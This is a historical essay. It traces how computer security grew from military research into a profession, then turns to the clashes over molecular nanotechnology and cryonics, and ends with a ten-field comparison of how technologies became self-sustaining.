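Hewlett's grants for cyber policy were small compared with what governments and companies already spent on computer security, the work of protecting computers and their contents from unauthorized access. The field had started from almost nothing. Denning (2003), in *Cyber Security as an Emergent Infrastructure*, recalled beginning a doctorate on the subject at Purdue University in late 1972, when few academics worked on it. The field had no journals, conferences or professional societies of its own, and a student could read its entire literature. Denning was not aware of any security industry at the time.

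The civilian side was perhaps a little more active than this suggests. Reed and Branstad's *Controlled Accessibility Workshop Report* describes a meeting on controlling access to computers, held that December by the National Bureau of Standards and the main American society of computer scientists. Denning could not have read everything, because the most important report on computer security was secret.

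### Secrets on shared computers

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, and a locked room protected them fairly well. In the 1960s engineers developed time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the US military's concern with computer security to this change, because one person's program could be in the machine's memory at the same time as another person's secrets. Universities were relaxed about the danger. Even in the late 1980s, MacKenzie's university in Edinburgh let people log in to a shared system with a four-letter password that could be an ordinary word and never had to change.

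The armed services had to be more cautious. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and intercepts other countries', told a computing conference that a military system had to treat its users' programs as hostile. Around the same time, a defence contractor proposed selling time on a computer that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realised it had no policy on this. That October the department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military.

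In *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), the task force proposed extending the rules for secret documents to computers. Someone with Secret clearance could open files marked Secret or lower, but not Top Secret. This rule was hard to enforce because the operating system, the software that runs a computer and divides it among its users, was too complex to test exhaustively. The task force concluded that no existing technology could protect secrets from users of the same machine who lacked clearance. The report's sponsors worried that readers would mistake it for official policy because government staff had helped write it, so they classified it. It stayed classified until 1975.

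The air force still wanted such a machine. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of its transport command, which sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for secret and ordinary missions. In 1971 Roger Schell, an air force major with a new doctorate in computer science, began sponsoring research on the problem. His commanding officer pressed him to get "expert opinion" behind the work, so Schell commissioned a panel in 1972. Its members included NSA staff, partly so that its findings would carry the intelligence agencies' implied approval.

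The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), said that "virtually nothing" then under way would solve the air force's problem. Commercial designers had guarded against accidents and dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. Every known "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system as a test, had succeeded. The panel said that a tiger team's failure would prove little, since the team might have missed a flaw. The same limit applies to outside assessors of AI companies. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the air force $100 million a year, for example by forcing it to run separate machines. The proposed research programme would cost $8 million, less than one month of those estimated losses.

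The panel also complained that Ware's report had not had its intended impact. Ware (2000), announcing that the report was available online, claimed that it had launched computer security in the Defense Department and ultimately elsewhere. Both had an interest in the answer, since the panel needed to justify a second study and Ware was judging his own report. The account given by Lipner, who sat on the panel, partly supports both. In it, Ware's report persuaded military users that they could not safely have the machines they wanted, but did not tell anyone how to build them.

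### The security kernel and the Orange Book

Schell's solution, which the panel adopted, was a security kernel. Designers would put the essential security checks into one piece of software that no other program could bypass or alter, and keep it small enough for people to analyse completely. Researchers then worked out mathematically which rules the kernel should enforce. Under the best-known result, the Bell–LaPadula model, people cannot read files above their clearance and programs cannot write secrets into less secret files.

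The second rule blocks an attack that the first does not. Suppose an officer with Top Secret clearance runs a useful program in which a spy has hidden extra instructions. The program has the officer's access, so it can, without breaking the first rule, read a Top Secret file and copy the contents into an unclassified file, where the spy collects them. If the kernel stops any program that can read Top Secret material from writing to a file with a lower classification, the copying fails, even if the officer suspects nothing.

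The air force never fully funded Project Guardian, its attempt to build such a kernel into a large commercial system, because some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The project ended in 1976. The panel's endorsement had got research started but did not sustain its funding. In an essay first published in 1979, Schell (2013) continued to argue that the Soviet Union had every reason to break into American military computers and needed only normally competent programmers to do it.

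By then the Defense Department was moving from commissioning secure systems to grading the ones that companies already sold. In 1981 it opened an evaluation centre at the NSA, with Schell as deputy director, and by 1983 the centre had largely settled its criteria, which people called the Orange Book after the colour of their cover. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes seven classes of protection. Systems in the highest class, A1, needed a mathematical proof that their design obeyed the security rules.

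Companies invested heavily in meeting the criteria, but Lipner records that government and industry eventually abandoned most of the scheme. Evaluations took years, so manufacturers were often selling a newer version by the time a product received its grade. Few buyers outside the military would pay extra for protection against spies with partial clearance. Digital Equipment Corporation, where Lipner then worked, spent most of the 1980s developing a system to meet class A1 and cancelled it in 1990 before putting it on sale.

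The military was more successful as a funder of research. It paid for much of the field's early theory, and the meetings it began in 1979 to discuss evaluation grew into a national conference that ran until 2000. But because the military chose which problem to study, researchers became expert at keeping secrets separate on a single large computer while other people were connecting thousands of small computers.

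### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the internet. The network then linked mainly universities, laboratories and military sites, and many of its users knew one another. The worm exploited flaws in common software, guessed passwords, and used arrangements that let people move between trusted machines without a password. It destroyed no files, and Morris had meant it as a harmless experiment. Each new copy checked whether another was already running on the machine, but Morris made the worm ignore the answer one time in seven so that administrators couldn't stop it with a false reply. Copies accumulated until the machines could do almost nothing but run them.

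Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* gives the usual figure of about 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris's, wrote in 2005 that this figure came from someone's guess that there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. Nobody could check the guess, because restarting a machine removed all trace of the worm.

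Computer scientists across the country spent two or three days analysing the worm. They telephoned one another with remedies, and sometimes wondered whether a fix that had arrived over the network was really another attack. William Scherlis handled calls at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military agency that sponsored the internet, and afterwards wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November a senior DARPA official happened to meet the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to put the team there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December, and a federal laboratory called that night to report an intruder.

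The worm was a clear catalytic event, since a new organisation existed less than five weeks later. Scherlis wrote his memo after the worm struck, whereas Kingdon's theory implies that specialists would already have had a plan. DARPA could act without one because it needed no new law and could give the job to an institute that the government already funded. CERT also started small, with four part-time staff at the end of its first week.

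Research changed as well, according to Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue who analysed the worm. In remarks published by Computerwoche, a German trade magazine, he recalled his advisers saying there was "no future in applied computer security research". After the worm, he said, many people suddenly saw that computing had outgrown the closely controlled mainframe and needed more practical security. The change he described was in applied research, since the military had been paying for theoretical work since the early 1970s. *History of Information Security at Purdue* partly supports his recollection, because the university's laboratory for detecting and preventing intrusions began work in the early 1990s. By then, however, the internet was growing so quickly that practical security would have attracted students even without the worm.

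Something like CERT would probably also have appeared without the Morris worm, perhaps a year or two later. In October 1989 another worm, Worms Against Nuclear Killers, spread through a different network that NASA and other agencies used.

### Trust among incident responders

The people who joined CERT practised a new occupation, incident response, which means helping computer owners stop attacks and repair the damage. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) draws on interviews with 17 early leaders of incident response. Most had not designed secure systems, and some had no security experience. Georgia Killcrece, an administrative assistant, watched colleagues answering the emergency phones, said "hell, I can do that", and later became a leader in helping other organisations start response teams.

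Responders had to share sensitive information because an intruder in one country often attacked computers in another. During the 1989 worm outbreak, scientists at different sites made small errors in their analyses and did not realise they were all studying the same program. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams, nearly all from US government agencies, formed a network to coordinate their work. Two years later the network became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

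FIRST's early members mostly trusted people they had met or whom a friend had recommended. New teams needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. Relying on personal trust became harder as the internet opened to business. By September 1996, 39 percent of FIRST's 59 members were companies, a larger share than came from civilian government or from universities. Companies might be competing with one another or have promised their customers secrecy. The following year, a task force of members warned that maintaining trust would be a major challenge.

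In June 1998, several leading responders published guidelines through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that sets the internet's technical standards. Each team was to state publicly whom it served, what authority it had, which incidents it handled and how others could contact it securely. A handbook published that December advised team leaders that technical experience was desirable in recruits, but willingness to follow procedures was far more important.

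A document could set out how teams should behave, but others still had to find out whether teams followed it. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to collect its members' reports, and one organiser recalled that "most of the global map was blank". In 2000, European responders created an accreditation service called Trusted Introducer. It listed any team that the others acknowledged as genuine, and for a fee it checked whether a team followed good practice and accredited those that did. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. The two men who designed the scheme had helped write the standards. Their companies won the contract to run the scheme and every renewal, apparently without serious competition.

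Even supporters of accreditation did not think it could replace people knowing each other personally. One founder called it a "boundary condition for trust", and people still had to build that trust in person. When European responders set up a two-day training course, participants asked for more time together, and the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

This is fairly good evidence that professionalisation can earn a group authority. Responders wrote the standards because they needed them, though no law required it, and officials later deferred to the group. The European Commission paid for the training course from 2002 to 2005, and the European Union's new security agency then used the course's materials to train national teams. By 2015 there were 316 response teams in 69 countries.

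### How hackers became experts

CERT's advisories announced that a flaw existed but often withheld how an attack worked. This frustrated hackers, who had swapped break-in methods on dial-in bulletin boards in the 1980s, and many of the administrators trying to keep them out. In November 1993 a hacker, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq, an open mailing list for the full details. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes staff from NASA and universities discussing flaws there with people who used hacker pseudonyms.

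Supporters of this practice, which they called full disclosure, argued that criminals already knew about many of the flaws, so secrecy mainly kept administrators from testing their own systems. They also argued that publication would embarrass companies into fixing their products. Opponents replied that it helped attackers, and some considered the pressure on companies little better than extortion.

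Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract the scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, then released a program that worked out the original passwords. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let people with little skill control someone else's Windows computer. Goerzen and Coleman point out in *Hacking Security* that these tools were also publicity. A program that anyone could download and try was harder for reporters to ignore than a technical argument about passwords.

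Hackers also needed to separate themselves from criminals, so they adopted labels based on the hats in cowboy films. Black hats broke into computers for gain or to do damage. White hats worked with system owners and software makers. Grey hats fell between the two because they might publish a flaw without the maker's consent but said they did it to improve security. This was boundary work as Gieryn described it, and security training bodies later took up the terms. A paper on the website of GIAC, which certifies security specialists, classes L0pht as grey hats because they published flaws instead of exploiting them.

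The line between security professionals and criminal hackers was not always clear. Max Butler was a security consultant who ran whitehats.com. In March 2000, The Christian Science Monitor's *It's harder to identify the bad guys online* reported that prosecutors had charged him with breaking into computers at NASA and the Defense Department.

Press coverage brought L0pht to the attention of Congress, according to Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025). On 19 May 1998, seven of its members testified to a Senate committee under their pseudonyms. The National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity* (2019) notes that they appeared alongside Peter Neumann, an established expert, at the first hearing on computer security as a whole. Mudge, the group's best-known member, told the senators that any of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The chairman, Fred Thompson, said, "We're going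 to have to do something about it."

People disagree about what the hearing achieved. SecurityWeek says it arguably first brought the subject to the forefront of government thinking. A 2015 Washington Post feature, *A Disaster Foretold*, calls what followed a tragedy of missed opportunity. The committee held two more hearings that year and then none until March 2000, and neither account identifies a law or programme that came from the testimony. The hearing probably improved the hackers' standing more than it improved internet security.

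Employers were already interested in hiring former hackers. In September 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers* reported that some of the largest American companies were paying them well to find weaknesses in their networks. In 2000 L0pht merged with a new security firm, @stake. Two years later Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. The company later hired several of its old critics, a policy that a member of L0pht described as "If you can't beat them, hire them". These hires included Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake.

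The hackers' campaign was only one reason Microsoft changed its mind. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda had spread through its software and infuriated its customers, and the attacks of 11 September had made every kind of security more urgent. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* draws on archives and dozens of interviews, and former hackers have reason to remember their own part as decisive. Shostack, in a blog post of the same title, thinks the history captures the period very well, but Shostack was part of that world too. It is easier to accept Goerzen and Coleman's more modest claim that when governments and companies suddenly wanted experts after 2001, the hackers had already spent years making themselves employable.

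Some hackers rejected the bargain. In the early 2000s an "anti-security" movement argued that publishing flaws only helped the security industry, and its members attacked white hats' computers so often that professionals began to treat being hacked as a rite of passage. Many employers have also remained wary. In a survey for HackerOne's *New Data Reveals Trust Gap Between Hackers and Organizations* (2023), 60 percent of security professionals said that hackers could not be fully trusted. HackerOne sells services that help companies work safely with hackers, so it benefits from publicising this distrust. Still, the result fits what Suchman called pragmatic legitimacy, since a company can pay hackers for what they find without approving of them.

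### Degrees and certificates

Universities and certifying bodies offered a more conventional way into the field. In 1999 the NSA designated the first seven universities as centres of academic excellence in security education. Denning reported that there were 36 by 2003. The title helped universities attract students, who could also apply for government scholarships in return for a period of government work. In a 2008 blog post Spafford, whose university was among the original seven, complained that the NSA had designated so many universities that the title now meant they were adequate at best.

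Individuals could earn certificates without a degree. The best known is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), which a consortium of professional associations launched in 1994. Candidates take an exam that surveys the whole field, from encryption to the physical protection of buildings, and need several years of relevant work experience. In 2005 the Defense Department began to require an approved certificate, such as CISSP, for many security jobs. Much of the later demand for certificates therefore came from official rules.

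Supporters argue that certificates give employers some assurance of basic knowledge and specialists from different backgrounds a common vocabulary. Critics doubt that they improve security. In 2010 a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that existing certificates mainly tested whether people could document compliance with rules, and so gave employers a false sense of security. In 2013 a National Research Council committee advised against professionalising the whole workforce. It reasoned that the work was too varied and changed too quickly, and that strict requirements might exclude talented self-taught people, as many hackers of the 1990s were.

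Neither group measured whether organisations with more certified staff suffered fewer break-ins. That would be difficult, because organisations often hide or fail to notice break-ins, and those with the most to lose probably hire the most certified staff. The economist Benjamin Edelman more directly tested a different kind of certificate, the seals that websites displayed to show that they would treat visitors' data properly. Sites with the best-known seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites in general. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the company that issued it did not check carefully enough to exclude them. Edelman's result shows that a certificate can become popular without being informative. It does not show that CISSP is worthless, because CISSP requires an exam and experience, which makes it harder to obtain than the seal was.

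### What commercial demand added

The military and its expert panels gave computer security its first research problems and some of its best theory, but a single patron could lose interest, as the air force did in 1976. Foundations hardly appear in these histories. Companies with computers to protect provided much more money, and more steadily. In 1994 a group led by a Russian programmer moved about $10 million out of accounts at Citibank, and the next year its parent company hired Steve Katz, whom The CyberWire's *History of Infosec* identifies as the first chief information security officer. By 2003 Denning described an industry worth billions of dollars a year, and Goerzen and Coleman later cited an estimate of about $170 billion.

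No foundation could have paid for a workforce of that size. The field also did not have to convince any one person of its importance, because if one bank decided that security was a waste of money, a specialist could go to another. Customers were also willing to hire people without an established reputation, because a company that hired former hackers to attack its network could see within weeks whether they had got in. Scientific panels and government committees, by contrast, choose people partly by reputation, which is why Schell's commanding officer wanted eminent names.

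Some of this demand came from laws and industry rules. From 2003 a California law required businesses to tell customers when someone had stolen their personal data, and soon afterwards the credit card companies imposed security rules on shops. Both made it more expensive to neglect security and created work for consultants and auditors.

Customers' money was less effective at making computers secure. As Slayton and Clarke observe, buyers cannot easily tell whether a computer system is secure, so its makers have little reason to spend heavily on security. The Orange Book was meant to solve this problem, but it failed partly because too few people would pay for systems with better grades. Companies found it easier to sell patches, monitoring and emergency help for insecure systems. The field could therefore support itself without solving the problem that had started it, and each new break-in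 brought it more business.

Paying customers also influenced whom the field protected. In *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, Slayton, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that security experts get their authority by persuading powerful actors that they have special skills, and the actors with the most money are governments and large companies. Some security firms have sold hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents. Citizen Lab, founded by a University of Toronto researcher in 2001, uses the field's methods to investigate such abuses. Its work depends largely on grants, as did most of the independent policy research Hewlett later supported, because the people who benefit can seldom pay.

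## Fields kept out of mainstream science

Hackers could prove their skill by breaking into a company's network, but supporters of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics had no comparable demonstration. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects by putting molecules exactly where a designer wants them. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. Both ideas became famous, but their supporters have spent decades at odds with scientists in the closest fields. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology clashed with chemists, and supporters of cryonics with cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living things.

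### Drexler's assemblers

The engineer Eric Drexler published the basic proposal in a scientific journal in 1981, but he became known for a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). It described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including copies of themselves. The book predicted pollution-free manufacturing, something close to immortality and the settlement of the solar system (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. He co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for such technologies, and in 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT.

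One of his readers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping to discover a new form of carbon. Smalley later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology. He became a leading campaigner for a national research programme, but he did not believe in assemblers.

In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers could not work for two reasons. First, to place one atom, a machine would have to control all the atoms around it, and the machine's "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. Second, the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to them and not come off.

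Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would carry a whole reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it against the object being built. The molecule's atoms are already bonded to one another, so nothing else has to hold them. In a flask, molecules collide at random and chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. A machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart. Cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. Drexler calculated that a well-designed device could perform about a million operations a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

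*Chemical & Engineering News* published this letter on 1 December 2003, with Smalley's answer and another letter from each man. Smalley now argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, because the outcome depends on the movements of many atoms at once and a robot arm can control only a few of them. Enzymes succeed because they surround the reacting molecules with a precisely shaped group of other atoms. But known enzymes need water, and nobody can make silicon crystals or steel that way. An assembler would therefore either have roughly the limits of a living cell or need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose other molecules, other positions or another product. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably were bound to make "a very, very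 short list".

By this stage Drexler and Smalley were disagreeing about how many reactions a machine can control by position alone, a question that experiments could settle. Drexler had calculations and Smalley had a chemist's experience, but neither had tested it. That same year, a Japanese group had published an experiment in which it used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical contact. This showed that such an operation was possible, but not that many others were.

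Both also worried about the effect on public opinion. Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, and nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Drexler thought that calling the danger impossible would leave the United States unprepared, and asked for an independent scientific review.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

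President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at Caltech on 21 January 2000 and asked Congress for about $500 million. On 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave the programme a basis in law. Agencies had been spending the initiative's money for about three years by then, although Muehlhauser dates its creation to 2003.

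Most of that money went to chemistry and materials science. By the time the programme began, researchers were using "nanotechnology" for many kinds of work on very small particles, coatings and electronic parts, and Drexler had started calling his goal "molecular manufacturing". He had little part in the initiative. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to him, claimed that politicians who voted for the money were still thinking of Drexler's version. If so, his popular success helped raise funds for scientists who rejected his main idea.

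An early version of the 2003 bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing. The final act instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. The National Research Council still considered Drexler's proposal when it carried out the study. Its committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular manufacturing systems might become, and recommended funding experiments to find out. This was fairly close to the review Drexler had requested, but it supported neither his confidence nor Smalley's.

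### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryonicists argue that memory and personality depend on the physical structure of the brain. They do not claim that anyone can revive a frozen person today, but they argue that if the cold preserves enough of this structure, later technology may be able to repair the rest. Many of them expect molecular machines like Drexler's to do the repairs, so cryonics and molecular nanotechnology share the unproven assumption that such machines can be built. Muehlhauser reports that by 2017, companies had preserved only about 250 people in some fifty years.

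Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, popularised cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) is the fullest account of what followed. Mike Darwin was a prominent cryonicist who called himself one of the war's "generals" and warned readers about his prejudices. By his account, cryobiologists were not hostile at first, and several advised cryonics societies or took their money for research. In 1968 Arthur Rowe advised a New York group by telephone on how to freeze its first patient. Rowe later became a severe critic who liked to say that expecting to revive a frozen person was like expecting to "turn hamburger back into a cow".

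Over the next two decades, cryobiologists used several methods to keep cryonicists out:

- Colleagues pressed scientists to resign from a cryonics advisory board. One of them, Armand Karow, believed that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of his connections.
- In 1981, according to Darwin, a supervisor threatened to dismiss an organ-freezing researcher who had privately arranged to be preserved.
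- In September 1982 members of the Society for Cryobiology voted overwhelmingly for a by-law that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation".
- In 1985 the governors refused to publish two abstracts about cooling dogs, a subject unrelated to cryonics, because cryonicists had done the work. The researchers had even agreed to leave out their affiliation and funding.

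The society also issued a policy statement against "cadaver freezing", and some members publicly called cryonics a fraud until cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryonics (1982), a magazine for supporters, printed part of a leaked agenda that proposed drawing "a clear line" between science and "a mortuary practice", an explicit example of boundary work.

Much of this history comes from cryonicists, and some parts are better supported than others. In *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, the blogger ciphergoth (2010) could find the by-law only on the website of Alcor, a cryonics company, but the same clause appears in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), so its existence is not in doubt. Darwin quotes board minutes and letters, but his claim that the society's president threatened a manufacturer with a boycott for selling storage vessels to cryonicists rests on one anonymous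 informant. The account of Karow's lost position is Karow's own interpretation.

In 1986 the cryobiologist Peter Mazur wrote to the society's lawyer that he was most troubled by known cryonicists whose research was "adequate scientifically". He feared that their presence would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away, and he objected to their charging customers for an unproven service. So the society was protecting its reputation as well as its scientific standards. It had some reason to worry, because in 1979 the public learned that a cryonics society in California had let nine bodies thaw, and many people confused the two groups. Cryobiologists also had useful work to protect, including sperm freezing, which first led to a successful pregnancy in 1953, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

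Cryonicists tried to answer with endorsements of their own. Biostasis' *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor" and lists signatories from MIT, Harvard, NASA and Cambridge. The letter has not brought cryonics into universities or hospitals. Its signatories endorsed an idea, whereas Paul Berg's committee had made a specific request.

### Did the quarrels hold these fields back?

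Muehlhauser tentatively suggests that both fields made the same mistakes. Their advocates sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields who could have supplied recruits and support. Those scientists resented the publicity and organised to exclude them. He adds that these mistakes may have made little difference, because the fields' central claims may be infeasible.

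The histories only partly fit his diagnosis. Drexler published in a scientific journal five years before his popular book, and the book drew Smalley into nanotechnology. Cryobiologists were still helping cryonicists four years after Ettinger's book. Their attitude hardened as cryonicists froze more people and began to attend the society's meetings. Darwin himself thinks one difficulty was that cryonics requires people to act now. Patients with spinal injuries can pay for research on a cure without changing their treatment today, but a cryonicist has to be frozen before anyone knows whether the procedure works.

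The Society for Cryobiology removed its by-law against cryonics in December 2017. In a 2018 statement, it accepted that people may choose preservation, but described this as "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Cryonics has since remained a small private service with little place in medicine. This is some evidence that hostility was not the main obstacle, since cryonics should otherwise have done better once the hostility eased. However, nine years may be too short to repair a reputation.

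If the obstacle was a lack of evidence, a successful demonstration should win over even scientists who dislike a field's proponents. This happened with in vitro fertilisation. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly because its advisers disliked their appearances in the press. They continued with private money, the first baby was born in 1978, and the council later changed its policy. Rocketry had a similar history. In 1920 *The New York Times* mocked Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in space, and in the 1940s Caltech researchers named their laboratory after "jet propulsion" because rockets had such a poor reputation. German missiles soon made rockets respectable to governments. Drexler compared his calculations to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik, and Darwin cited Goddard as a precedent.

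These examples support the simpler explanation, but we remember them because the inventors were right, so we can't use them to estimate how many workable ideas failed because hostile researchers in neighbouring fields kept them from getting money. Nuclear fusion also complicates the explanation. Darwin complained that governments had spent $20 billion on it over forty years without producing any useful power, yet nobody expelled fusion researchers from physics. They already belonged to the profession, and the sun and the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion works. A field with a distant goal can therefore have mainstream support if established scientists pursue that goal and can publish smaller results along the way.

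Lack of evidence probably explains most of cryonics' failure. Nobody has revived a whole mammal after storage at cryogenic temperatures, and it may take centuries to learn whether a customer's preservation worked. The quarrel probably did more harm to molecular nanotechnology, because researchers could have tested parts of Drexler's proposal in 2003, but the largest programme in the field had little interest in testing them.

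### Both fields in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, is now running those tests. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler had cited in the debate with Smalley. They attach specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and lower a flat silicon chip onto one of them, with the voltage switched off. Pulling the chip away breaks some bonds and moves atoms between the molecule and the chip, in either direction. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports removing a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

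The next step was to add atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing a pair of carbon atoms on a prepared site in 184 of 197 attempts, and drawing an X with 18 carbon atoms. It also reports building two short carbon chains side by side in four steps, each of which worked between 84 and 97 percent of the time. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports adding carbon to bare silicon, without the prepared sites, in only 107 of 197 attempts. But a redesigned molecule, in which the main change was replacing one germanium atom with carbon, removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts.

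These results contradict Smalley's broader claim, since simple mechanical motion in a vacuum did produce the intended reactions. They also show why he was worried, because position alone was not enough. The researchers had to find the right molecule and prepare the surface, much as Drexler had said an engineer would. The list of reactions is still short, and errors accumulate. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives about a 70 percent chance of completing both chains without a mistake. At 93 percent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries, unless the researchers could correct errors along the way. The main carbon experiments also required a temperature of 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) reasonably calls the work a step towards molecular assemblers, which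 remain a long way off.

Support for the idea has widened a little. The Canadian government and the banknote printer that backs the company helped pay for the carbon work. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that positions individual molecules to make new materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

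Cryonics has benefited from progress in cryobiology, but its central claim is still untested. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota cooled rat kidneys to a glass-like state without ice, stored them for up to 100 days, and transplanted them successfully. Nobody has done the same with a whole brain. Some providers now use chemicals to fix the brain's structure in place. Sparks Brain Preservation lists this service at $45,000 (*Services*).

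Doctors are less dismissive than the old policy statements might suggest. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information in the brain for a future revival. But 47 percent thought preservation was unlikely to make revival possible, and 28 percent found it plausible. The company Tomorrow.bio cites the survey on its home page as showing "a relevant chance" that revival will work. However, the 25.5 percent estimate covers only whether the information survives. Revival would also require a way to repair the brain, which nobody has.

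## Ten technology fields compared factor by factor

Molecular nanotechnology is also one of ten fields that Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment compared in an unusual study of both successful and unsuccessful fields. They did the work in connection with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied very large risks. They wanted to forecast new technologies and learn how someone might speed up some of them ahead of others. Because a convincing history of a single field can still omit something vital, they drew up a long list of possible influences and checked every field against it.

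Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining: artificial intelligence, fusion power, solid-state batteries, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, DNA nanotechnology (building tiny structures out of DNA), genetic circuits (sets of genes designed to switch one another on and off) and clean meat (meat grown from animal cells). The two that did not were molecular nanotechnology, which Snodin and Kinniment call atomically precise manufacturing, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme to reverse ageing by repairing the damage it does to the body.

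### Coding a field year by year

The comparison uses 29 yes-or-no questions, called factors, answered for each field in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. "Risk-tolerant funding" is a yes if the field received more than $1 million that year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted that the work might well fail. "Early prototypes exist" is a yes once a physical device does at least part of what the finished technology would do. A fusion reactor that produces far too little energy to be useful would count.

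They also chose an origin year, when someone first deliberately worked on the technology, and an establishment year, when the field became self-sustaining. To judge whether a field still relied on one small group of people or funders, they looked for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and researchers who agreed on their goals and main problems.

Snodin and Kinniment judged that quantum computing had too little activity and funding in 1993 to sustain itself as a field. A quantum computer would use the quantum behaviour of matter to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. At the time, a few theorists were working on the idea, apparently with money from physics institutes and other funders of basic science. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer quickly find the prime factors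 of very large numbers, and much of the world's encryption relied on nobody being able to do that.

By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and inviting research proposals, and physicists had built the first quantum logic gate, a basic component of a quantum computer. Snodin and Kinniment therefore coded the field as self-sustaining from that year. Under their definitions, the logic gate is an early prototype and the call for proposals is a sign of government interest, so the answers to several questions could change within three years.

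Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, give their reason for each date:

| Field | Establishment year | Main reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought the researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
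| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
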